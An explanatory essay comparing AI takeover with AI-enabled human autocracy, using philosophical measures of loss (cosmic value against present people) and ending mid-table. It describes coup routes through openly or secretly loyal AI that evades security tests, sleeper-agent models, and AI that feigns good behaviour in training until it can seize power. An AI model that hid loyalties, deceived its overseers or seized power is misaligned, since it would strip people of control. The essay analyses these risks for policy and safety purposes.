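# AI Takeover Compared with Human Autocracy: Counting Present People or the Long-Run Future

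## The two outcomes and the question of which is worse

People who study the long-term risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) worry about two ways in which almost everyone alive could permanently lose control of the future. In an AI takeover, AI systems pursuing unintended goals seize power from people. In a human autocracy, one person or a small group uses obedient AI to rule everyone else, and nobody can remove them. Writers disagree about which would be worse, partly because they disagree about what to count when comparing them.

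Which outcome is worse matters in practice because some policies lower the risk of one and raise the risk of the other. Suppose a government considers merging the country's leading AI companies into a single national project. With no domestic rival to race against, the project's managers could spend longer on safety, and they could guard one site better than five. But whoever controlled the project would hold a technology that no competitor could match. The merger would therefore make an AI takeover less likely and permanent rule by one person more likely. A minister deciding whether to go ahead needs to know how far each probability would move and how bad an AI takeover would be compared with an autocracy, since the same shift in probabilities could justify the merger or count against it.

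This is close to a real debate over whether to centralise AI development in a single project. In the United States, a congressional commission has called for a "Manhattan Project" for AI. The research organisation Forethought considered the general idea in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). It concluded that a single project is probably bad on balance because it concentrates power, but called this verdict very uncertain. Even *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay on the dangers of a single project, grants that decentralised development may make high safety standards harder to maintain.

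Many policies reduce the risks of both AI takeover and human autocracy. For example, auditors who search an AI model for hidden objectives might find loyalty to a secret human master or a goal that nobody intended, and either discovery helps. Which outcome is worse matters when reducing one risk means accepting more of the other.

### AI takeover

An AI system is *misaligned* when it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales (2024) summarises why some people expect misalignment to end in a seizure of power. They argue that some future systems will choose actions to promote a goal, either because developers want systems they can direct toward a goal or because training happens to produce systems that work this way. Almost any goal is easier to reach with money, computers and energy, so systems with very different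 goals share a reason to gather them. If AI systems come to outnumber people, outperform them and run much of the economy and the armed forces, an attempt to seize power might succeed. Nobody has a reliable method for giving a system goals that include respect for human flourishing, so nobody can assume that the systems would use their power kindly. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini call this argument the Problem of Power-Seeking.

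Bales doubts that AI systems will seek power without limit. A system that aims to make as much money as possible, with no bound on when or how, could use nearly any amount of power, but one whose goal is to advise on a single stock trade within the next minute would gain little from it. He considers it an open empirical question whether training will produce such open-ended goals, and he regards the existing arguments for the most extreme scenarios as speculative.

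An *AI takeover* is a seizure of effectively all power by misaligned AI systems, against their developers' intentions and on behalf of no human group. The word "seizure" excludes the slower process that *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes, in which AI replaces human labour and thinking bit by bit until votes and consumer choices no longer steer the economy, the culture or the state. The phrase "on behalf of no human group" excludes cases where AI systems could seize power from everyone else on one person's orders.

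### Human autocracy and the AI-enabled coup

*Human autocracy* is lasting, unchecked power over the world, held by one person or a small group and secured by AI that obeys them. No dictator has had this, because even the most brutal ones depended on soldiers, officials and workers who could refuse to cooperate. The most discussed way it could happen is an *AI-enabled coup*, in which a small group of people uses advanced AI to seize power illegitimately.

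Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is the fullest account of how such a coup might work. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and leaders of the companies or agencies that build the most advanced AI, and they identify three routes to a coup.

One possibility is AI that is openly loyal to the leader of an institution, which can come about without any conspiracy. In one scenario, an army under pressure from a rival power buys AI-controlled robots to replace its soldiers. The head of state insists that, as commander-in-chief, he must be able to give them orders. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but never settle which comes first when the two conflict. Eventually the robots carry out an illegal order that human soldiers would have refused.

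Another is secret loyalty. A chief executive who has replaced his engineers with AI systems can tell those systems to build the next generation so that it covertly serves him. Each generation then builds the same loyalty into its successor, and a few generations later it is present in military robots that have passed every security test. Researchers have already built "sleeper agent" models that conceal a goal until they can act on it, although this kind of deception was reportedly still basic and easy to discover in 2025.

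The last is exclusive access to very capable systems, which requires no AI in the army or civil service. A few people with sole use of AI far better than anyone else's at weapons design, hacking and political strategy could break into robots that others have deployed, or secretly build a drone force in factories with no human workers to raise the alarm. They would not have to match the whole military. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from stepping in.

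The routes reinforce one another. An executive with openly loyal systems inside his company can use them to plant secret loyalties outside it, and if his systems are also the best in the world, outside auditors may be unable to detect what he has done. All of this assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in the relevant fields and robots that can do a soldier's job. The support for it consists of argument, invented scenarios, and the historical record of ordinary coups, of which more than 200 succeeded between 1950 and 2010. Mature democracies rarely have coups because their soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to do the same, a safeguard that obedient machines would remove.

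A successful coup in one country would not by itself produce human autocracy. The country must also gain such dominance from rapid AI progress that its new ruler can control the rest of the world, and the ruler must use AI systems to preserve his goals indefinitely. A coup is not strictly necessary either. An elected leader could dismantle the checks on his power in stages, and Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that the first project to build AGI grows into a de facto world government after a large enough burst of AI progress.

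Some cases start as one outcome and end as the other. A would-be dictator might stage a coup with AI that only pretends to be loyal, then rule for a while until the AI systems seize power for themselves. This case counts as an AI takeover, because an outcome counts as human autocracy only if it lasts and rests on AI that really obeys.

The same authors advise governments to avoid a single centralised AI project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. Misaligned AI is the obvious example of such a risk, so anyone applying the advice has to make the minister's comparison. The baseline for judging how bad each outcome would be is the *good outcome*, a future with neither an AI takeover nor a human autocracy. Such a future could still contain wars, bad governments and a good deal of waste.

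### What people lose when they lose power

Both outcomes involve *disempowerment*, meaning that people lose the ability to shape their collective future, whether or not they stay alive and comfortable. Bales analyses disempowerment using two notions of power. Someone has *power over* you to the extent that they can get you to do what you otherwise would not do. This need not be bad. Bales gives the example of an honourable basketball coach who runs the players' training with their consent and for their good. He calls illegitimate power over a person *domination*. *Power to* is the capacity to do a broad range of things, above all to build a flourishing life, with food, shelter, friends and meaningful work. Losing that capacity is *incapacitation*.

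Given this distinction, AI systems could gain power without people losing any. Power over others does require someone to be dominated, but power to do things can grow for everyone at once. A researcher who cures cancer, for example, gains a great deal of it while increasing everyone else's. The usual argument that AI systems will seek power concerns power to do things, so a further argument is needed to show that people would end up worse off. Bales thinks such arguments exist, for instance that the systems might take the resources people live on, but each depends on contested claims about what future systems will want.

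He adds a third kind of loss, *disenfranchisement*, in which humanity as a species no longer influences the decisions that shape civilisation. His example is a future in which people keep most of Earth while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a galactic civilisation there. Life on Earth might go well, but humans would have a say in almost nothing that happens.

Disenfranchisement in this sense does not occur under a human dictator. Bales's definition requires that no process with a central role for humans steers civilisation, and he explicitly counts the whims of a single ruler as such a process. That is a sensible place to draw the line for a theory of what AI might do to the species, but the difference is harder to see for an ordinary citizen, who has no more say under a dictator than under a machine. Disempowerment as defined above applies to individuals, so a human autocracy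 disempowers everyone except the ruler and perhaps a few associates. Even those associates have reason to worry, since a ruler with loyal AI no longer needs them.

Writers also differ on whether human extinction counts as disempowerment. Dung, in *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, gives it as an example of permanent disempowerment. Bales keeps the two separate, while noting that nonexistence tends to preclude influence. Separating them is better for comparing outcomes, because someone who is dead has fared very differently from someone who is rich but cannot vote.

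Four fates are therefore possible for someone alive when either takeover happens:

- The new rulers kill her, deliberately or as a side effect of something else they want.
- She lives but they mistreat her, through poverty, forced labour, imprisonment or worse. In Bales's terms she has lost her power to build a decent life.
- She lives comfortably and has no power. Her days may be pleasant, but she has no influence over where society goes, and the rulers could withdraw the comfort whenever they chose.
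- She lives and keeps a share of power, as citizens of a functioning democracy do today.

The good outcome gives most people the last of these, though some would still suffer under bad governments. Either takeover could bring any of the other three, and different people could get different ones. For example, an autocrat might enrich his own nation and starve another. Bales's divided galaxy falls between comfort without power and a share of power, since people there govern only Earth.

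### Two ways of scoring the loss

The *cosmic measure* scores a future by the fraction it achieves of all the value attainable over the long run, including from settling space. Because the long-run future could hold vastly more lives than the present, what happens to people alive today barely affects the score unless it changes what comes later. The score depends mostly on who eventually controls the resources of other star systems and how they use them.

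The *present-people measure* scores a future by how well it goes for people alive at the time of the takeover. On this measure only the four fates matter, and an empty galaxy is bad only if someone now living minds. The measure fits naturally with person-affecting views in ethics, which hold that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, so failing to create happy people is not in itself a loss.

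Suppose a ruler wins permanent control of the world and keeps all eight billion people rich and healthy for the rest of their lives. He has no interest in space and forbids anyone to leave Earth, so the rest of the universe stays empty. This comes fairly close to the good outcome on the present-people measure, though how close depends on how much it matters that people have lost their say. If most of the attainable value lies beyond Earth, it is a near-total failure on the cosmic measure.

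In another case, AI systems take over, kill everyone and settle the galaxy, creating something that humans would recognise as partly worthwhile. Little could be worse for people alive at the time, but this outcome still ranks above the generous ruler on the cosmic measure. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, expects that misaligned AI systems that seized power might waste large parts of the future and still create a lot of value by human standards. In what he calls a rough research note, he leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. He compares them partly by how well each kind of ruler would use the "cosmic endowment", the resources of the reachable universe. He says very little about whether the people alive at the time would survive.

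If the generous ruler and the galaxy-settling machines were the only two dangers, two ministers could agree on every probability in the merger case and still vote opposite ways. The minister who counts living people would accept some added risk of autocracy to prevent an AI takeover, while the minister who counts the long-run future would refuse.

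## Measuring by the fraction of long-run value

A sane minister might judge the merger by its effect on the long-run future because of how many lives that future could hold.

### How many lives there could be

In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) estimates how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own. He assumes it has about 10¹³ (ten trillion) stars. In his cautious estimate, people stay biological and an average star supports 10¹⁰ of them, so 10²³ people could be alive at once. If each lives for about a century, every second of delay in settling those stars means that more than 10¹³ potential lives are never lived.

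His larger estimate assumes that minds run on computers instead of in bodies. He thinks an advanced civilisation could get 10⁴² operations per second out of one star, and a human brain performs about 10¹⁷ or fewer. Ten trillion stars could then run about 10³⁸ minds at a time, which comes to roughly 10²⁹ lives lost for each second of delay. He does not rely on a still larger published figure, 10⁴⁶ lives a century, because it assumes that a civilisation could use all the energy now going to waste, and no known technology comes close to that.

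The exponents are rough. The larger estimate relies on molecular machinery that nobody has built, and it assumes that a simulated person has experiences like ours. But Bostrom's argument depends only on the totals being huge, so an error of a factor of a million would not change it much. On the cautious estimate, a delay of less than a thousandth of a second loses as many potential lives as the eight billion people alive today. Today's population is less than one part in ten trillion of the 10²³ people who could live in a single century, and the stars could support tens of millions of such centuries.

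A *total utilitarian*, who thinks the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing, must find these numbers overwhelming. Bostrom points out that someone who values friendship or noble character more than pleasure will agree, as long as she thinks each additional good life adds about as much value as the one before and does not discount a life because it comes later. He thinks the conclusion still holds if she relaxes either condition somewhat.

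### Why safety matters more than speed

Bostrom thinks making technology safer matters more than speeding it up. Galaxies last for billions of years, and nothing people do now is likely to change the date of space settlement by more than a few decades. If the stars stayed useful for one billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1% of the total value, the same as one extra percentage point of risk that settlement never happens. Since the stars will last longer than that, he concludes that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, would accept an even longer delay. He says that getting advanced AI a year sooner adds one part in ten billion to the cosmic resources available, so cutting risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of a hundred million years.

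Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or to permanently and drastically curtail its potential. By this definition, the generous ruler who forbids space travel would cause an existential catastrophe without hurting anybody. AI systems that left everyone on Earth in peace but wasted the rest of the galaxy would quite possibly cause one too.

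Bostrom also considers utilitarians with a person-affecting view, for whom extinction is bad chiefly because it ends lives early. It would take perhaps 40 years on average from each of the six billion people alive when he was writing, or 240 billion years of life in all. He puts this loss in the same broad range as the harm from poverty, hunger and disease. He concludes that these utilitarians should treat existential risk as very important, but not to the exclusion of everything else.

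Counting only present people can still give astronomical values if some of them might live to enjoy the settled universe. Medicine could learn to halt ageing within their lifetimes, and Bostrom thinks it unwise to put the chance below 1%, given how badly people forecast technology. The value of living that long depends on how much one person can benefit from vast resources. Bill Gates does not seem enormously better off than many people of more modest means. But if future technology could keep turning resources into longer life and greater mental powers without diminishing returns, even a 1% chance would be worth an astronomical amount to someone alive today. Someone who counts only present people would then have an enormous stake in avoiding catastrophe. She would also have a reason to hurry that the total utilitarian lacks, because anyone who dies of old age before the technology arrives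 gets nothing. She has to weigh those deaths against the risk that hurrying kills everyone.

Derek Parfit had already made the basic point while assuming a much smaller future. At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expects most people to see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. He thinks the difference between that war and extinction is very much greater, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will stay habitable for perhaps another billion. With today's population, the first war would kill about 7.9 billion people, and extinction would add another 80 million deaths. Someone who counts only those deaths will agree with the view Parfit expects most people to hold. His own answer depends on counting the survivors'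 descendants and on the survivors managing to rebuild.

### What a fraction of value claims

Since nobody knows whether the right total is nearer 10²³ or 10³⁸, people who compare takeovers usually talk about fractions. Give the best attainable future a score of 1 and a universe that stays empty a score of 0. Then, writing V for the total value of a future,

score = (V − V of the empty universe) ÷ (V of the best future − V of the empty universe).

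People who disagree about how many lives space could support can still agree that a given ruler would achieve a third of the possible value. A future with more misery than happiness scores below 0. A score of 0.3 could describe a future certain to achieve 30% of the possible value, or a gamble with a 30% chance of perfection and a 70% chance of no value. Anyone who judges only by expected value will rate the two equally.

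A fraction of long-run value depends on the reference point. Some writers measure against the best possible future, and others against whatever people would achieve if they stayed in charge. These could be far apart. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) describes human extinction and misaligned AI takeover as roughly zero-value futures, but mainly argues that a future in which we avoid both could still fall far short of what is possible. Suppose people who stayed in charge would achieve only 0.2 of the value of the best future. AI systems that did a quarter as well as people would then score 0.25 against the human future but 0.05 against the best one. If a writer quoted "25%" without the reference point, readers could take it as a fraction of the best future and overestimate the value of AI takeover fivefold.

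To compare the two takeovers, we need the loss from each, measured from the good outcome. Call the scores of the good outcome, AI takeover and human autocracy g, a and h. The *loss ratio* is

(g − a) ÷ (g − h).

If the good outcome scores 0.5, AI takeover 0.1 and autocracy 0.3, the loss is 0.4 from AI takeover and 0.2 from autocracy, so AI takeover is twice as bad. If autocracy scores only 0.05, its loss rises to 0.45, the ratio falls to about 0.9, and AI takeover becomes slightly less bad than autocracy.

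### Estimates for AI takeover

An AI takeover scores 0 only if the AI systems create nothing of value, and Greenblatt does not expect that. In a 2023 forum exchange, he guessed that a future controlled by AI systems after a takeover would have 10–30% of the value of one under human control, which he called a lot of value. His guess for a future controlled by aliens was 50–90%. By human control he seems to have meant something like today's Western governments and AI companies remaining in charge, so his figures do not directly estimate the value of a future under an autocrat.

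Greenblatt thinks that almost all the value in the future will come from people or AIs who set out to create it, after long reflection and with help from minds much smarter than ours, and that very little will be a by-product of ordinary economic activity. A fairly small group of altruists could therefore matter a great deal. Suppose that people with 10% of the wealth care about filling the universe with good lives, while everyone else cares about status. The status-seekers might spend their money on prized land on Earth or the prettiest stars, and the altruists could buy most of the computing power cheaply. He also expects thoughtful people to largely converge on moral views like his own. He expects less convergence from AI systems, because current training methods would probably give them complicated and slightly wrong values, and slight errors can greatly reduce the value created. If two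 rulers both want to create good experiences but disagree about which ones are good, each might think the other gets a hundredth of the possible value from the same computer.

Part of this argument fails under an autocrat, because the altruists can buy up the computing power only if somebody will sell it, and a ruler who owns everything need not sell. Unless he is an altruist himself or gives some of it away, human control loses one of the advantages Greenblatt counts in its favour.

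The person debating Greenblatt also gave numbers: 100% for aligned AI built tomorrow, 50% for aligned AI built in a hundred years, 15% for unaligned AI built tomorrow and 25% for unaligned AI built in a hundred years. A century's delay should barely change the long-run value, but this person halved the figure for aligned AI and explained that they care less about humanity as a species than about the people, relationships and communities that exist now, most of which will be gone in a century. These figures mix present and future value, so they don't estimate the same quantity as Greenblatt's.

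The critic also found it bizarre to expect aliens to do better than AI systems, since AI systems learn from human writing and people will try hard to align them, whereas aliens would have no connection with us. Greenblatt replied that he was judging only the AI systems that succeed in taking over, and that a takeover is strong evidence that the attempt to align them failed. He treated his numbers as tentative because he had spent only about one day on the question, and he guessed that the people whose judgement he would trust had spent less than three working years on it between them.

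Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is far more pessimistic about AI takeover. In 2022 he sorted possible futures into seven bins and gave rough odds for several scenarios. The table shows his odds, converted into percentages, for the scenario in which humanity never builds superintelligence and aliens don't conquer it.

| Bin | What it covers | Humans without superintelligence |
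|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | At least 95% of the future's potential value | 14% |
| Weak Utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as filling our part of the universe with glorious human civilisations | 68% |
| Pretty Good | Less than that, but at least as good as filling it with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 | 3% |
| Conscious Meh | Plenty of conscious experience, no worse than an empty universe | 7% |
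| Unconscious Meh | Little or no conscious experience, no worse than an empty universe | 7% |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than an empty universe | 1% |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physics allows | about 0% |

These odds add up to an 82% chance of some kind of utopia, but the expected share of the possible value could be much lower. Weak Utopia runs from just under 95% of that value down to some unknown and perhaps tiny share of it, and Soares also guesses that giving up superintelligence for good would make the future orders of magnitude worse than it could be. The bins therefore separate wonderful futures from empty ones but are poorly suited to working out a loss ratio. Soares called his numbers rough, unstable and off the cuff.

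He expects a future controlled by misaligned AI to be worth close to 0. He thinks values like ours came from peculiar features of our evolution, such as living in groups where success depended on more people than close kin. Aliens might share some of that history, but AI systems get their goals from training that rewards them for being good at tasks. He thinks such goals would most likely lead them to fill space with tiny repetitive structures, with nobody there to enjoy them. He guesses that aliens would do orders of magnitude worse than even unassisted humans, and that AI systems would do much worse than aliens. Greenblatt ranks the three in the same order, but with much smaller gaps.

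Neither Soares nor Greenblatt thinks the survival of people on Earth would change the score much. In a reply reproduced under the LessWrong post *I think there's a fallacy in going from "slight caring"*, Soares wrote that rogue superintelligence would permanently ruin the future even if it kept humans as something like zoo animals. Greenblatt thinks a takeover probably would not kill everyone, and that extinction would not make a takeover very much worse.

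None of these estimates covers an autocrat. Soares mentions a stable totalitarian regime as one way humanity might cripple itself, but doesn't say how much value would remain. *Solving alignment isn't enough for a flourishing future* cites him as giving a 100% chance of utopia if people succeed in directing superintelligence towards our ideal objectives, but an autocrat would direct it towards his own. *Alignment to evil* argues that if the people who control superintelligence are not committed to the common good, they will aim it at whatever they like, and the result will fall short of utopia and could be a dystopia. Any estimate for an AI or a human autocrat depends on whether value grows in proportion to the resources used and on whether the ruler's values improve with reflection.

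### Davidson's case that a human ruler might be worse

Davidson does not give a number either, but he compares the two rulers directly. He starts with an average person and an average AI system, and thinks the AI is nicer. Evolution rewarded selfishness and cruelty whenever they were advantageous, and ordinary life still does, because other people cannot see our thoughts and see only some of our actions. Developers choose what to reward in an AI system. They train it to be helpful, harmless and honest, can monitor nearly everything it does, and reward it for kindness far more often than any child is rewarded for it.

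Average people don't seize control of the world, and the average AI system might not either, so the comparison has to be between the people and the AI systems that would. Even if the average AI system has better values than the average person, the AI ruler could be worse than the human one, because we know roughly how much human values vary, but AI values could turn out to be almost anything. As an invented example, suppose people's values follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, where higher scores are better, and AI systems' values follow one with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3. If only those below −2 seize power, the average human ruler scores −2.4 and the average AI ruler −3.6. Davidson drew a graph of this kind, in which the AI ruler uses the cosmos less well than the human one.

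He then rejects the graph, or at least its cut-off line. He thinks that whether someone seizes power depends mostly on whether they respect the law and other people's freedom, and only somewhat on how good their long-term goals are. Developers could fail to make an AI system *corrigible*, meaning willing to accept correction and control, and still succeed in giving it decent goals. If the correlation between willingness to seize power and bad values is only 0.3 among AI systems but 0.8 among people, and the same proportions of each seize power as before, the average AI ruler now scores about −0.4 and the average human ruler −1.9. The comparison therefore depends on these two correlations, which nobody has measured.

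Davidson gives reasons to expect a human takeover to lose a large fraction of long-run value. People who would take over the world are more likely to be narcissistic, manipulative and callous, though he allows that a secure ruler surrounded by abundance would have less reason to mistreat anyone. Humans can also be sadistic or vengeful, and he thinks AI systems probably won't be, even if their values are strange. He gives a lot of weight to competence too. An AI system able to seize the world would have to be extremely smart, and he expects it to avoid disastrous mistakes in, for example, handling threats from rivals. This seems to me his weakest point because, as he says, a human ruler who listened to AI advice could do equally well.

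He also worries about judging by the AI models of early 2025, because future systems may do most of their later training on automated tasks such as writing software. That training would reward a desire to make steady progress and use resources well, and would give the systems much less practice at being kind. Such systems could fill the future with things that people would find worthless.

### The replies

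Many of the comments on Davidson's post are objections to this starting point. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, thinks the argument holds only if alignment turns out to be easy. He would accept it for systems trained mostly to predict text, with a little human feedback afterwards, but he expects developers to rely much more on rewarding successful outcomes. Davidson asked whether this would make a takeover worse or only more likely. Hubinger answered that it would do both, because the same difficulty that makes an AI system want to take over also makes its values worse. In terms of the example, he thinks the correlation for AI systems is much higher than 0.3.

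Another commenter thinks that good behaviour in training is almost no evidence of an AI system's values. A capable enough system would behave well whatever its goals, in order to earn its reward and wait for a chance to take over. If that is right, training gives the average AI system no advantage in the comparison with human autocrats.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who now runs the AI Futures Project, appears to have written a reply arguing that readers had taken the post's title, which says only "might be worse", for a stronger claim than it is. The writer recalls the question as a common topic at the Center on Long-Term Risk, where Kokotajlo used to work, and says that he and others had concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation than AI takeover. He thought Davidson's arguments supported that conclusion, with significant uncertainty.

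One objection is that cruel people mostly care about what happens near them. A dictator might make life terrible around his palace but have no strong wishes about galaxies he will never see. Most of the universe could then go fairly well, and this measure depends almost entirely on how most of the universe goes. One reply is that a dictator determined to keep power would not leave those galaxies to other people. He would send machines to convert them into stores of energy, to keep himself alive for as long as physics allows. I find neither account of the dictator's psychology convincing enough to rely on, yet a human autocracy could score near 0 or near the good outcome depending on which is right.

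A commenter on Davidson's post argued that a human takeover would be easier to recover from, because a human ruler can die or change his mind. Another replied that the ruler would ask his AI systems how to cement his power. If he failed, his rule would not have been lasting human autocracy, so the argument is more about how often a human seizure of power becomes permanent than about how bad permanent rule would be.

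Almost all of this is about what a ruler would do with the universe. Davidson mentions human extinction only once, to say that some humans may not care about it per se. One commenter objected that AI systems that seize power are much more likely to kill everyone, because almost no competent person wants human extinction, while many of the goals an AI system might end up with would lead to it. Another replied that no human has ever had enough power to test this. This commenter argued that Hitler might have killed more than 95% of humanity if he could have replaced anybody he liked with an AI system, and that this would be little different ethically from extinction because the survivors would be powerless. The first commenter thought it would be extremely different, because the survivors could still hope for something better.

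## Measuring by what happens to people alive today

The philosopher Jan Narveson argued in 1973 that making people happy is good but creating happy people is morally neutral. If he is right, the vast number of potential lives in Bostrom's 2003 estimates gives nobody a reason to act, because people who never exist cannot miss the lives they might have had. Only how things go for people who do exist would then matter. Person-affecting views all start from roughly this thought but disagree about which people to count.

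### Which people count

Three views about whose interests count are common. A *presentist* counts only people who are alive now. A *necessitarian* counts only people who will exist whatever we choose. An *actualist* counts everyone who exists now or will exist, but not people who could have existed and never do.

Suppose the government votes for the merger today, an AI takeover ten years later kills everyone, and one of the dead is a two-year-old girl. A presentist minister would have given her no weight, because she wasn't alive when he voted. An actualist who foresaw her birth would have given her full weight. A necessitarian counts her only if she would also have been born had the vote gone the other way, and she almost certainly wouldn't have been.

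Parfit (2017) explains why in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*. Most people would never have been conceived if their parents' lives had gone even slightly differently. A merger would move thousands of engineers to a new site and change the news that everyone else reads. Within a few years it would affect which children are born to people with no connection to AI, and eventually the populations with and without the merger would have nobody in common.

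The present-people measure avoids most of this trouble by counting only the people alive on the day of the takeover. They exist in all three futures, whether AI systems seize power, an autocrat does, or neither happens. The measure therefore compares different lives for the same eight billion people, and all three views agree that those people count.

The date on which people are counted still matters to a minister voting ten years before the takeover. About 130 million people are born each year and about 60 million die, so by the time of the takeover 1.3 billion people would have been born and 600 million would have died. If he counts living people because they have something to lose, it would be odd to ignore a child who will be two at the takeover and have as much to lose as anyone.

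### People who owe their existence to the takeover

Parfit imagines a woman called Clare who can conceive a child now or wait two months. A child conceived now would die of a disease at forty, while one conceived later would live to eighty. Most people think she should wait. But if she doesn't, she makes nobody worse off, because her child has a life worth living and would otherwise never have existed. Parfit calls this the *non-identity problem*. It also arises when a society chooses a cheap energy policy that worsens global warming, causing floods and heatwaves that kill people centuries later. Those people would never have been born under the expensive policy, so the cheap one is worse for none of them.

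The same goes for the subjects of an autocracy. Imagine a ruler who lets the people he conquered live well, but arranges for every later generation to be poor and ignorant and to die by forty. As long as the later generations have lives worth living, his rule isn't worse for any of them, because without it other people would have been born instead. On the view that an outcome is bad only if it is worse for someone, he does no harm after the first generation, even if his dynasty lasts a million years.

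Parfit thinks results like this are a decisive reason to reject the view. Others look for a compromise, such as what Parfit calls a Two-Tier View, on which harm to people who owe their existence to the harmful choice counts for something, but for less than if they would have existed anyway. The philosopher David Boonin agrees that such choices can make things much worse, but denies that they are wrong. He compares them to keeping money that could have saved a distant child's life. Even if Boonin is right about wrongdoing, his view doesn't support ranking takeovers only by their effects on people alive today, because he concedes that the outcome is worse.

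Parfit's own solution is that causing someone to have a good life benefits them, even though they would have lost nothing by never existing. One outcome is then worse than another in one way if it benefits its people less than the other would benefit its own people, even if they are different people. He calls this a wide person-affecting principle, though it allows an outcome to be worse without being worse for anyone.

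Parfit applies his principle to a case in which everyone discovers how to live for a thousand years but can no longer have children. The last generation would live very well, and then human history would end. Parfit thinks this would probably be very much worse than humanity's survival, because the gain to us would be small compared with the good lives that very many future people would miss out on. Anyone who accepts his principle will mostly agree with the cosmic measure, so a minister who wants to count only living people has to reject the principle.

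### The asymmetry

Hardly anyone is neutral about creating miserable people. In Parfit's example, Sam will either suffer for fifty years or never exist. Almost everyone thinks it would be worse if Sam existed, although never existing would not have been better for him in the ordinary sense, since he would not have been there to benefit. People who combine this judgement with Narveson's accept the *asymmetry*, the view that creating miserable people is bad but failing to create happy people is not.

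Parfit thinks this can't be right. If Sam's suffering is bad for him in itself, and not just by comparison with some alternative, then a happy person's life should be good for her in the same way. He allows only that our reasons not to harm people may be stronger than our reasons to benefit them. Defenders can reply that someone we create to suffer has a complaint against us, while someone we never create has none. Parfit grants that this reply has some force, but adds that people with good lives would have reason to be grateful to us.

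The asymmetry can reverse the ranking of the two takeovers. If AI systems kill all eight billion people and nobody is ever born again, the loss is eight billion early deaths, and it never grows. Now take an autocrat who kills nobody. The population stays at eight billion and people live for eighty years, so 100 million are born each year. If he makes life worse than nothing for one in ten of them, he adds ten million victims a year. Count each wretched life as equal to one early death, and the autocracy becomes the worse outcome after 800 years. A regime that relies on obedient AI might last for millions. (An AI takeover would carry the same penalty if the AI systems went on creating people, or conscious machines, who suffered.)

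A strict presentist would disagree, since none of those victims was alive at the takeover. An actualist should conclude that whichever future comes about, the other would have been better. If the autocracy happens, its victims are actual people and count, so extinction would have been better. If extinction happens, those victims are merely possible and don't count, so the autocracy would have been better.

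The asymmetry also causes a problem for the baseline, because even the good outcome would contain some lives that are worse than not existing, if only through illness. If those lives count against a future and happy lives never count in its favour, a long enough good outcome is worse than the death of everyone alive today. The loss from AI takeover is then negative, which makes the loss ratio useless.

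Someone who accepts the asymmetry can avoid this by letting happy lives offset miserable ones but never add value beyond that. But this weaker version also makes autocracy look less bad, because if the autocrat's later generations had nine contented people for every wretched one, they might be no worse than an empty world.

### Bostrom's risky operation

Counting only living people also changes how much risk of extinction looks worth taking. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when to launch superintelligence if only the interests of existing people matter. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who can either have an operation that might kill him or do nothing and die soon. About 170,000 people die every day, and the rest of us will die within decades unless something changes. A superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure diseases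 and reverse ageing.

Bostrom assumes that the average person has about 40 years left without superintelligence, which is the rounded difference between global life expectancy at birth (roughly 73) and the median age (a little over 30). He assumes that with superintelligence, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at 0.05–0.08% a year, the level of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. At a constant risk of 0.07% a year, people would live for about 1,400 years on average.

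Let x be the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone immediately. Launching raises average life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds whenever x is below about 97%. Small changes to the inputs hardly matter. If the yearly risk of death were 0.05% or 0.08%, the threshold would move by only about a percentage point. It depends much more on two assumptions, that superintelligence would cure ageing and that everyone would get the cure. If people gained only 20 extra years, the threshold would fall to 33%.

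The 97% figure compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom's fuller models allow for waiting while safety research continues. If the launch is delayed by a year, the average person has a 2.5% chance of dying before it happens, but the launch becomes somewhat safer. If the risk of extinction starts at 50% and safety work cuts it by a twentieth each year, the formula in his appendix puts the best launch date about nine years away, when the risk is still 32%. If safety work cuts it by only a hundredth each year, the best date is now, because too many people would die during the wait.

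Someone who also counts future generations should accept much less risk. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily taking a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity. He worried that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to gamble more.

### Better lives, longer lives and the worse-off

Bostrom's general version of the condition allows for life getting better as well as longer. Write m₀ for the yearly risk of death now (1/40), m₁ for the risk after a successful launch (1/1,400), and q₀ and q₁ for how good a year of life is before and after. Launching now beats never launching if

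x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀).

Bostrom then adds two complications. The first is a *discount rate*, which makes a year of life worth less the further away it is. In the calculation, this has the same effect as raising both mortality rates by the same amount. The second is diminishing returns to longer life. Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying on the spot, even though the average number of years is the same whether they accept or refuse. Bostrom uses a standard curve with a parameter taken from health economics (0.26), which makes the value of a life proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74. A life of 1,400 years is then worth about 14 times as much as one of 40, rather than 35 times.

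The table shows the threshold that follows from each assumption in the simple choice between launching now and never.

| Life after a successful launch | Highest tolerable risk of extinction |
|---|---|
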